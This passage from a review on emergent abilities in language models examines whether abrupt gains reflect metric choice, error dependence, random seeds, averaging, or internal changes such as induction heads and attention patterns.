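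The 92% would mean little if almost all BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the benchmark often scores a task in several ways, and that the other metrics show no emergence. They also warn that, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few combinations would probably show a jump by chance.

Classifying a jump by its emergence score also depends on the cut-off and on which models are included. Berti and colleagues report that the cut-off was 100 and consider it too strict. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. For GPT-3's three-digit addition scores, the range across all eight model sizes is 80.25 points and the median step is 0.25, which gives an emergence score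 of 321. With only the four largest sizes, the median step is 7.5 and the score drops to about 11, even though the metric, the task and the jump at the largest size are the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump under Multiple Choice Grade. They used the Brier score, which for a question with two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave the right one. The jumps disappeared. On a single question, if the probability of the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

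A benchmark score is an average over many questions. If the questions flip from wrong to right at different model sizes, the average rises gradually even though each question flips abruptly. A jump in the average requires many questions to flip at nearly the same size, and the metric does not explain why they would. The formula p^L doesn't explain a jump on multiple-choice questions either, because the grade depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* also objects to the Brier score as a replacement metric, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning which option goes with which question.

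### Jumps made to order

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce abrupt gains by changing only the metric. They chose networks that process images, in which researchers had not reported such gains. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, in a range of sizes. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly for some cut-offs.

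They did much the same with networks that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single images rose gradually, but a jump appeared when a network earned a point only for classifying every image in a group correctly. In AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Brando Miranda, one of the three researchers, compares this to an intervention, where one changes a single variable to see its effect.

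The vision experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump. An abrupt change in a network would also produce one, so the experiments cannot show that harsh metrics caused the jumps in language models.

### From "wholly" to "some"

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion as they revised their paper. In the first abstract, from April 2023, they called existing claims of emergent abilities "creations of the researcher's analyses". In the May 2023 abstract, they still attributed emergent abilities to the choice of metric, but concluded only that such abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models".

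In its main text, the May preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* calls metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the version published at the NeurIPS conference calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". The conference version also allows that other abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. This weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the experiments rescored a limited set of tasks and models. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query several of the models with reported jumps, such as Gopher and PaLM.

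Publicity for the paper went further than either version. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer says that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". That doesn't follow from the experiments, which rescored existing models and didn't forecast how larger ones would perform. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities are "still unpredictable".

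### When errors are not independent

The formula p^L assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and equally likely. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, but defend it as an approximation that gives curves of the right general shape.

Assuming that token errors are independent can make a large difference to the predicted exact-match score. Suppose that 90% of the tokens in a set of ten-token answers are right. If the errors are independent, about 35% of the answers are completely right. If every answer contains exactly one wrong token, the exact-match score is 0. If all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers, the score is 90%. Differences in difficulty between questions have a similar effect. If a model's probability of getting each token right is 1 on half the questions and 0.80 on the other half, the average is still 0.90, but the model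 gets about 55% of the answers completely right.

Later experiments suggest that errors do depend on one another. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three recent models with about 200,000 prompts on tasks such as adding long numbers, reversing lists and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They report that a formula that assumes independent errors does not fit the results well. They instead fitted one in which small errors accumulate over the length of a task and cause a wrong token once they cross a threshold. This formula predicts near-perfect accuracy on short tasks and a decline as tasks get longer.

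Their formula worked in most cases but failed completely for ordinary addition by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula fitted again when the prompt told the model exactly which procedure to follow. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that, without those instructions, the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, a change in its score may reflect a change of method, which no formula with a fixed error rate could capture.

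*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found another kind of dependence, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best in this comparison, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. Accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on, and the models made still more mistakes when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier steps. Larger models were just as susceptible to this effect, but models trained to reason at length before answering were not.

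Some tokens may also matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes one error rate for a few key tokens, such as facts and logical connectives, and another for the rest, which the surrounding text largely determines. A 100-token answer with nine key tokens would then behave more like a nine-token answer than a 100-token one. The paper builds this model from other researchers' findings and does not fit it to a benchmark, so the correction is plausible but not yet measured.

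These findings change the shape of the curve, but a metric that requires many things to go right at once will still usually turn a smooth improvement into a steeper one. The findings also make the formula unreliable for predicting how steep the curve will be or where it will rise.

### Why does the per-token probability rise?

Rescoring leaves the models' answers unchanged, so it cannot explain why a larger model gives better answers. The formula takes the rise in per-token probability as given. That probability would rise both in a network that gradually became more accurate at each digit and in one that had just learned to carry.

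For the formula to produce a jump, the loss must also fall quickly. Suppose every tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss, starting from a per-token probability of 0.50. The exact-match score on ten-token answers then rises from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42%, 65% and 81% over a 100,000-fold range of model size. This rise starts slowly and is far more gradual than the one in GPT-3.

The contrast is clearer when GPT-3's three-digit addition scores are converted back into losses. If the score is the exponential of minus the total loss on an answer, then the loss is minus the logarithm of the score. This gives a loss of 6.5 for the smallest model, 4.7 at 6.7 billion parameters, 2.5 at 13 billion and 0.2 at 175 billion. Each doubling in size removed about 5% of the loss up to 6.7 billion parameters and about half beyond that. A single power law would remove the same percentage each time, so the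 curve still bends after the effect of exact match is undone.

This calculation is rough because the small models got very few sums right, and those may have been the easy ones. In about 1% of the problems both numbers are below 100, so a model that could add only such small numbers would score about 1%. In that case, the loss on a typical three-digit sum could have been falling steadily from a much higher value without affecting the score. Measuring the probabilities directly would settle this. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that some sharp transitions do appear in continuous metrics.

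### What if the whole answer matters?

Even where the metric creates the jump, it may be the right metric. Wei points out that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. A metric could give more credit for 37 than for −2.591, but how much more would be arbitrary, and neither answer is useful.

Miranda disagrees, at least about arithmetic. He told AIhub that a school pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because nobody concludes from a single slip that the pupil can't do mathematics. Partial credit helps a teacher judge what the pupil has learned, but someone who needs the sum for an invoice cares only whether it is right. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether people's judgements have thresholds of this kind.

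Many practical tasks resemble the invoice because one bad step can ruin everything after it. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply when that height is around one metre. The hurdle is a real part of the race, so describing only jump height would leave out whether the athlete clears it, which decides the result.

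Sinha and colleagues calculate how much the choice of metric can matter for long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the longest task that a model completes at least half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That length rises from 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step to 693 at 99.9%. This improvement of less than one percentage point would look like stagnation on a graph of accuracy per step, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Their experiment shows that the independence assumption is too simple, so the figures illustrate the effect but do not predict it for any particular model.

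A smooth metric is useful to a forecaster only if it helps predict the score that matters. We can measure how high an athlete jumps and compare it with the known height of the hurdle, but the blog post argues that we may not know how to break a complex task into simpler parts until a model has solved it. Wei likewise says that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

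## Which jumps remain when the metric is continuous?

A metric is continuous if a small change in a model's output probabilities always produces a small change in the score. Switching to a continuous metric removes jumps that come from all-or-nothing scoring, but not jumps in the probabilities themselves.

Some jumps remain when the metric is continuous. Berti and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues saw a sharp rise even with partial credit on a few tasks, including naming chemical elements and transliterating words into phonetic symbols. Later experiments looked for such cases more systematically.

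### A threshold in the pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues compared several metrics on the same checkpoints. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and two sets of maths word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. At the same loss, models of all three sizes scored about the same.

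For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score as well as accuracy. On all three metrics, the models began to do better than guessing at about the same loss.

The improvement in the Brier score before that point is misleading. Du and colleagues add up the squared errors over all four options, so lower scores are better. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 1.5 on average, because it scores 0 when A is right and 2 otherwise. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by switching from the first method to the second, without learning anything about the questions. Until the loss reached the threshold, the models scored no better than 0.75.

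Two continuous metrics can disagree about whether a model is improving. Xia and colleagues measured the probability models gave to the correct option on BIG-bench questions, and found that it rose steadily on almost every task. Du and colleagues reply that the probability of the wrong options rose too, and that the two diverged only at the end of training. A model that learns what a plausible answer looks like will improve on Xia's measure without getting better at choosing between answers.

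Du and colleagues, however, found a point where performance starts to rise, rather than a jump. Their formula sets performance to zero when loss is above a threshold and lets it rise steadily as loss falls below it. This supports the claim that extrapolating from earlier scores gives no warning of the improvement, but it is weaker evidence that abilities arrive suddenly.

They also couldn't check the threshold in other model families, because the largest model in the open Pythia family never beat guessing on MMLU or the maths problems, and LLaMA's developers had not released intermediate checkpoints. The value of 2.2 applies only to their own training text and tokenizer.

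Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) report a sharper change. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the biographical facts. Learning changed abruptly as they increased either the size of the model or the share of biographies. Both transitions also appeared in the validation loss, which is continuous.

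### Same size, different seeds

All these curves come from only a few training runs, so a jump between two model sizes could partly be luck. To find out how much luck matters, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from scratch many times at each size, using 250 random seeds for a counting task and 200 for an addition task.

In the counting task, a network is given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write out every number from one to the other. In the addition task, it writes the sum backwards, starting with the units, and gets hints that mark the position of each digit. The networks trained on counts up to length 30 and sums up to length 35. The test used counts of length 60 and sums of length 40, so a network could pass only if it had learned a method that extends to longer problems.

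At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one group of networks solving most of the longer problems and another solving hardly any. This is why some seeds gave a smooth trend and others an abrupt one. If a researcher trains one network per size, the curve jumps whenever a network from the failing group is followed by one from the successful group. Using the same seed at every size doesn't prevent this, because the starting parameters that a seed gives a small network have no meaningful relation to those it gives a larger one.

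To see how this affects summary statistics, suppose that failing runs score 5%, successful runs score 95%, and larger networks succeed more often.

| Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score (mode) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 40% | 41% | 5% |
| 60% | 59% | 95% |
| 70% | 68% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% | 95% |

The success rate and the mean rise steadily, while the mode jumps from 5% to 95% once more than half the runs succeed. A researcher who trains a single network will probably see a score close to the mode. The mean is smoother but doesn't describe any actual network, since none scores near 41%.

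Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition task. The mode jumped at a certain size. The mean rose more gradually, as did the share of runs that got over 20% of the sums right and the average score of those runs. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where the change was more abrupt.

In the counting task, when the researchers made the networks wider without adding layers, the mean score fell over part of the range before rising again. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, and the mean fell only because fewer runs succeeded. Someone looking at the mean alone might have concluded that wider networks count less well.

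Averaging over seeds doesn't remove all the abruptness. In the addition task, no network of the smallest size could handle the longer sums. Highly successful runs then appeared suddenly, at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. (Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier tokens.) Success became the usual outcome only in larger networks. Zhao and colleagues take the size at which successful runs first appear as the minimum capacity the task requires. With only one run per size, they would probably have overestimated that minimum.

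The number of seeds limits how precisely anyone can locate this minimum, much as the number of problems on a test limits how low a score it can record. If networks of a given size succeed 1.5% of the time, 200 runs still have about a 5% chance of producing no successes, so a capacity that seems to appear suddenly may already have been present but rare.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure. The two clusters remained, so exact match had not created them, though in the counting task the failing cluster was more spread out. They used the worst token because errors are rare and averaging over the whole answer would hide them. The choice of continuous metric therefore also affects how visible the split is.

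In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main auxiliary verb. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the main-auxiliary rule gives correct English. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger networks tended to follow one rule consistently, but which rule depended on the seed.

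The grammar results also show that the mean can change abruptly. The mean score over the 80 seeds jumped from nearly 0% to 80% when 10% of the statements the networks were trained to copy had a nested clause, which favours the main-verb rule.

### Eighty versions of one language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and randomized the weights of its last attention layer and output layer. They made 80 versions with different seeds and trained each further on a mix of news text and MMLU practice questions.

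When practice questions made up 5% of the mix, most versions scored close to 0% on MMLU. At 10%, scores fell into two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, every version scored around 25% or better. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model three times the size, did the same with only 10%.

Guessing would score 25%, so the versions in the failing cluster, which scored near 0%, were failing to give valid answers rather than choosing wrong options. The split therefore separates models that can use the multiple-choice format from models that can't, and is much weaker evidence of what they know. This may not explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. They suggest that MMLU's threshold comes from its harder questions.

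The two clusters also appeared in the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. To check that this wasn't noise, the researchers used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. With 10% practice questions, the p-value was below 0.001, so a distance this large would be very unlikely if there were only one cluster. This continuous metric also revealed clusters among the weakest models, which accuracy had hidden by scoring them all near zero. The ordinary training loss, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

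This experiment shows that random differences in a small part of a language model can decide whether it relearns a skill. It can't show how often complete training runs would split in the same way. All 80 versions kept the same trained lower layers, so they may have varied less than independently trained models would. But the researchers deliberately used too little data to restore the model's full MMLU score, which may have made failures more common than in normal training.

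The evidence from complete training runs is limited. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that found runs with different seeds differed little on familiar data but sometimes a great deal on unfamiliar data. Their own counting, addition and grammar tests all required networks to go beyond their training examples, so results on these tests may vary more than results on familiar material. It is unknown how much addition results would vary between runs of a model the size of GPT-3.

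### When averaging hides the jumps

In the experiments with many seeds, an average over runs looked smoother than any single run. Averaging over different kinds of text can have the same effect. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network learns separate skills, which they call quanta, and that the loss falls smoothly because it averages over many of them.

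They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that networks learn the most frequently used skills first. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the share of examples that need the k-th skill is

p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose each example needs one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on its examples from b to a. A network with the n most common skills still has the higher loss on every example that needs a rarer one. Adding up the shares of those examples gives an average loss of roughly

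L(n) = a + c·n^(−α)

where c is a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss follows a power law in model size. The power law appears even though the network acquires every skill in a single step.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial data consisting of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether three particular positions in a string of 100 ones and zeros contain an odd or even number of ones. With the frequencies they chose, the most common puzzle accounts for about a third of the examples and the hundredth for about 1 in 1,800. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each puzzle, while the average loss followed a power law. The exponent did not always match the prediction. For training steps, it was about 0.45 instead of 0.29, because many puzzles took less time to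 learn than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the model usually underestimates this exponent.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that several skills help to predict these tokens. This explanation is hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is learned in discrete units, and accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

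"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens by which parameters would have to change to improve the model's predictions. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, fairly close to the expected 1.08. But on the puzzles, the same method gave an exponent of about 1.1 when the true value was 1.4. Because the method can be that far off, the agreement on real text is weak support for the theory.

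Even so, the model suggests why many questions on a benchmark might flip from wrong to right at nearly the same size, which the choice of metric doesn't explain. The questions might all need the same skill, or skills that are about equally common in the training text. If they needed skills of very different frequency, the benchmark score would rise gradually. Later work also supports the idea that averages hide sudden changes. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had hidden.

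Averages can create jumps as well as hide them. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) looked at easy and hard questions separately. As models grew, performance on the hard questions got worse before it got better, while performance on the easy questions improved, declined, and then improved steadily. These trends cancelled out for a while, which kept the overall score flat. The score began to rise sharply when performance on the easy questions started improving again. A forecaster who separated the questions by difficulty could have seen these changes while the overall score was still flat.

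### Thousands of models at once

In *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities with a Comprehensive Statistical Analysis*, Sun and Wang (2025) averaged over models instead of questions. They argued that most evidence for sharp jumps comes from a few famous models, so they analysed public leaderboard scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. According to Berti and colleagues' summary of the results, none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. The fitted curves were continuous but often rose and fell in waves. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores on three of those then declined.

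Most of these benchmarks count right answers, so a continuous metric can't explain this smoothness, but pooling different model families could. Suppose ten families each go from 0% to 100% on a task in a single step, but at ten different sizes between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. The average across families would then rise by only ten percentage points at a time.

Model families probably do differ in this way, since developers use different data and train for different lengths of time. Some developers also use what they know about a benchmark's tasks when they train a model, without training on the test questions themselves. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that this distorts both comparisons between models and claims about emergence. Two models of the same size may therefore be on opposite sides of a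 jump.

Sun and Wang allowed for differences between architectures by treating architecture as a random effect. If that adjustment only moves a family's whole curve up or down, it can't line up jumps that occur at different model sizes. They also fitted the curves with a generalised additive model, whose smooth functions tend to round off a sudden step.

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, models of different sizes shared one curve and one turning point. On most tasks, the sizes no longer shared a curve when the same scores were plotted against training compute, so averaging scores across models at equal compute could have blurred the turning point.

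Given Sun and Wang's result, someone who knows only how many parameters a model has should still not expect a sharp threshold at any particular number. The result is much less useful to a developer who is about to train a larger version of one design. To find out whether individual model families jump, researchers could fit a separate curve to each family or order the models by loss. Developers' reported losses are not directly comparable, but Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public text and correcting for differences in how the models split it into tokens.

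## What changes inside a network when an ability appears?

Two networks could have the same score curve during training for different reasons, one because a new mechanism formed and the other because many small errors gradually shrank. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure the networks' internals independently of the score. They can then check whether that measurement changes when the score does, and whether interfering with the mechanism changes the score.

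*From Approximation to Emergence* sets a demanding standard for evidence that links a new ability to changes inside a network. Researchers should identify a feature or circuit (a group of parts that work together) that predicts the ability, and show that disabling it removes the ability and restoring it brings the ability back. They should also have a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold at which the ability appears. Few studies meet all of these conditions.

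### Attention heads and induction

Much of the evidence concerns attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head's output for token i is the weighted average

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the weight on token j and vⱼ is the information the head reads there. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern. A head might spread its weight evenly over the whole text, or put nearly all of it on the preceding token.

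Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later says "Ada" again. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quill" is marked as following "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, gives most of its attention weight to the token with that record and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. This works even if the name never appeared in training, because it depends only on the repetition.

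Olsson, Elhage and colleagues identified these heads by showing models a repeated sequence of random tokens (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). A head qualified if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence, and made the model more likely to predict that token. This test doesn't use a benchmark score. The researchers followed 34 transformers (networks built from layers of attention heads, usually with other processing in between) through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early period, visible as a bump in the training loss. The models also became much better at using context in that period, as measured by how much lower their loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Both losses are continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the change.

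Experiments by Olsson and colleagues suggest that the two changes did not coincide by chance. When they altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement in using context shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of that improvement. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar change in a small, controlled task. The loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction circuits formed in the second layer, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Earlier in training, the first layer's heads had helped through their direct link to the output. After the drop in loss, cutting that link lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the network had replaced one method with another.

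In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) come close to providing the mathematical model that the standard requires. They proved that training a simplified transformer on a minimal task changes its parameters in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time.

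An ability can also persist while the parts that perform it change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested every head at about ten checkpoints in each of three language models with roughly a billion active parameters. Induction appeared within about the first 2% of training in all three. But of all the heads that performed it either when it first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third did so at both points. In one model, the two strongest early heads put 165 and 156 times as much weight on the right token as they would have if they had spread their attention evenly. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. Someone tracking only one of these heads would have seen induction disappear, even though other heads in the model still performed it.

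### Patching an ability into an earlier checkpoint

Patching tests whether an internal quantity matters by copying it from one state of a model into another. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to study what changes between the last checkpoint before a model acquires an ability and the next one. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run.

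Each task was a single prompt in which the model had to finish a string it had already seen once, complete a repeated word, supply the next number in a list, or name the right person in a sentence where John gives something to Mary. Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present if the model gave the correct token a higher probability than any other. For each model that passed this test at the end of training, they searched for the first checkpoint that passed it.

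On the string-copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues had found that final scores vary between seeds, and here the timing did too. Two models of the same size could acquire the ability at very different points in training, though larger models acquired it earlier on average.

Requiring the correct token to rank first could make a tiny change look like a jump, as Multiple Choice Grade can. Baherwani and colleagues therefore also plotted the token's probability. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints, so the ranking requirement had not created the jump.

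It is less certain how abrupt the change was. After step 512, the Pythia developers saved checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, or about every 2 billion tokens, so a change that took 50 steps would look the same as one that took 900. The data show only that the change happened within about 0.7% of the training run.

For the patching, the researchers ran the first successful checkpoint on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran the preceding checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the recorded one, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Patching the top 16 together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching fewer recovered less. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned to put its weight on the preceding token and another on the token to be copied.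 In the sentence about John and Mary, one head's weight had moved from John to Mary.

The patch changes only which tokens the heads draw on, so the earlier checkpoint must already have been able to use the information from those tokens. Most of what the ability required was therefore in place before the model could pass the test. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing. However, the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the correct answer, from more than a hundred candidates in the largest model, so the selection was not independent of the score.

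A stricter test would choose the heads on one prompt and patch them on another. In a related test, Baherwani and colleagues compared the top 16 heads for different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter model. On average, shared heads made up 23% of the combined set, against about 5% for heads picked at random, though the overlap ranged from 7% to 46% depending on the seed. They also found that the model could succeed on different prompts for the same task at different times, so an average over many prompts could hide the jumps.

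### What happens when the pattern is supplied?

Nobody knows in advance which attention pattern a network needs for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built tasks with a known pattern. In the linear-map task, a small transformer receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of its three assigned input bits are 1. The three positions differ between output bits but stay the same throughout training.

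Finding only two of the three positions doesn't improve a network's guesses. If the first two bits are 1 and 0, the answer is 1 when the third bit is 0 and 0 when the third bit is 1, so a guess is still right only half the time. The loss therefore stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped, and each drop came when the network learned one output bit.

The researchers also measured the entropy of each head's attention weights. Equal weights on 16 tokens give an entropy of 4 bits, and equal weights on three give about 1.6. During one of the drops in loss, the entropy of two heads fell sharply as they jointly learned the positions for that output bit. Someone could detect this change without looking at the loss.

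They then trained the network again, adding a constant to the attention scores of the correct positions before converting the scores into weights. The loss now fell smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the added constant, but finished learning in under 1,000 with it.

In a second task, based on cellular automata, longer inputs made the flat stretch much longer. When the network was given the pattern, the flat stretch lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of input length. The jump disappeared because the network no longer had to find the pattern. The metric stayed the same, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had removed jumps by changing it.

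The delay also depends on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the cellular automata. These tasks use patterns based on position, whereas induction heads must find their target by its content. The language models in the study were also small and their tasks elementary, so the results don't show that GPT-3 had to learn an attention pattern before it could do three-digit addition.

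### Grammar before and after a structure forms

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found an internal change that came before the ability it supported. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and looked for attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. To measure this structure, they tested how well they could identify each word's grammatical parent from the attention weights alone. To measure the ability, they checked whether the model scored a grammatical sentence higher than an ungrammatical one paired with it.

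In runs with three seeds, the internal measure rose abruptly at a consistent point in training, as the loss began to fall steeply. The grammar score took off afterwards. Both changes remained on continuous metrics. The researchers dated each one by finding the time t that maximised

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the measure and Δ is a fixed number of training steps. This is the point where the slope increases most. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the formula can date a change but can't show that it was sudden. For that, one has to look at the curves themselves.

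Chen and colleagues then penalized attention between grammatically related words during training. With this penalty, neither change clearly appeared, and the model did not acquire the more complex grammatical abilities. The penalty discourages all attention between these words, whatever its purpose, so it is a rather blunt test of whether this structure is necessary.

Rewarding the structure throughout training helped at first but made the final model worse, while suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps improved later performance. Across random seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate with the models' abilities. Its appearance is therefore some warning that grammatical ability is coming, but its strength is little help in predicting how good the model will be.

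Krakauer and colleagues reject most claims of emergence in language models, but they regard this as a candidate because the improvement came with a new internal structure that seems to allow a simpler description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the mechanism behind an ability can develop gradually even when the ability appears abruptly, as in grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples.

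A large, sudden reorganisation inside a network is not necessarily the one that produced a given ability. In one of the models that Xu studied, the share of heads that mainly attend to the first token of the text jumped from 7% to 70% between two sampled checkpoints, but induction had appeared more than 100 billion training tokens earlier.

### Three conditions for emergence

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, propose that researchers call a capability emergent only if three conditions hold as training data, computing power or model size increases:

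1. Performance improves nonlinearly on a task that needs the capability.
2. Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
3. The network learns a structure in the data that the capability depends on, and progress on the capability follows the learning of that structure.

Three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 arguably meets the first two conditions, since Wei and colleagues list addition and subtraction as emerging at the same model size. We can't tell from Brown and colleagues' scores whether it meets the third.

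Lubana and colleagues tested their definition on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties go with which things, such as that a man can walk but a telephone can't. During training, transformers' scores on several narrower tasks rose suddenly once the models had learned the grammar and the rules.

To explain the timing, the researchers used percolation, the study of how connections spread through a network. In this network, each thing and each property is a dot, and a line joins any pair that the model has seen together. As lines appear at random, the dots at first form only small clusters. Past a threshold, one cluster quickly takes in a large share of the dots, even though each new line is a small change. In a random graph with E things and K properties, this happens at around √(E × K) lines. With 400 things and 900 properties, that is about 600 of the 360,000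 possible lines.

The percolation model predicted how the point of emergence moved when the researchers changed the structure of the data. This is impressive because they deliberately leave "structure" undefined, and in a large network someone could nearly always find something that changed at the right moment. A prediction about a new dataset is harder to fit after the fact. The researchers could make one because they had designed the language and knew its structure more exactly than anyone knows the structure of ordinary text.

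Several measures changing together are weaker evidence of an internal change if they all come from the model's output. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to generate Shakespearean text one character at a time, using five seeds. At around step 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of its misspellings peaked and then collapsed. The loss curve showed no similarly abrupt change. They interpret these results as an abrupt internal restructuring, but they measured only the generated text and acknowledge that the link to the network's internals is still an open question.

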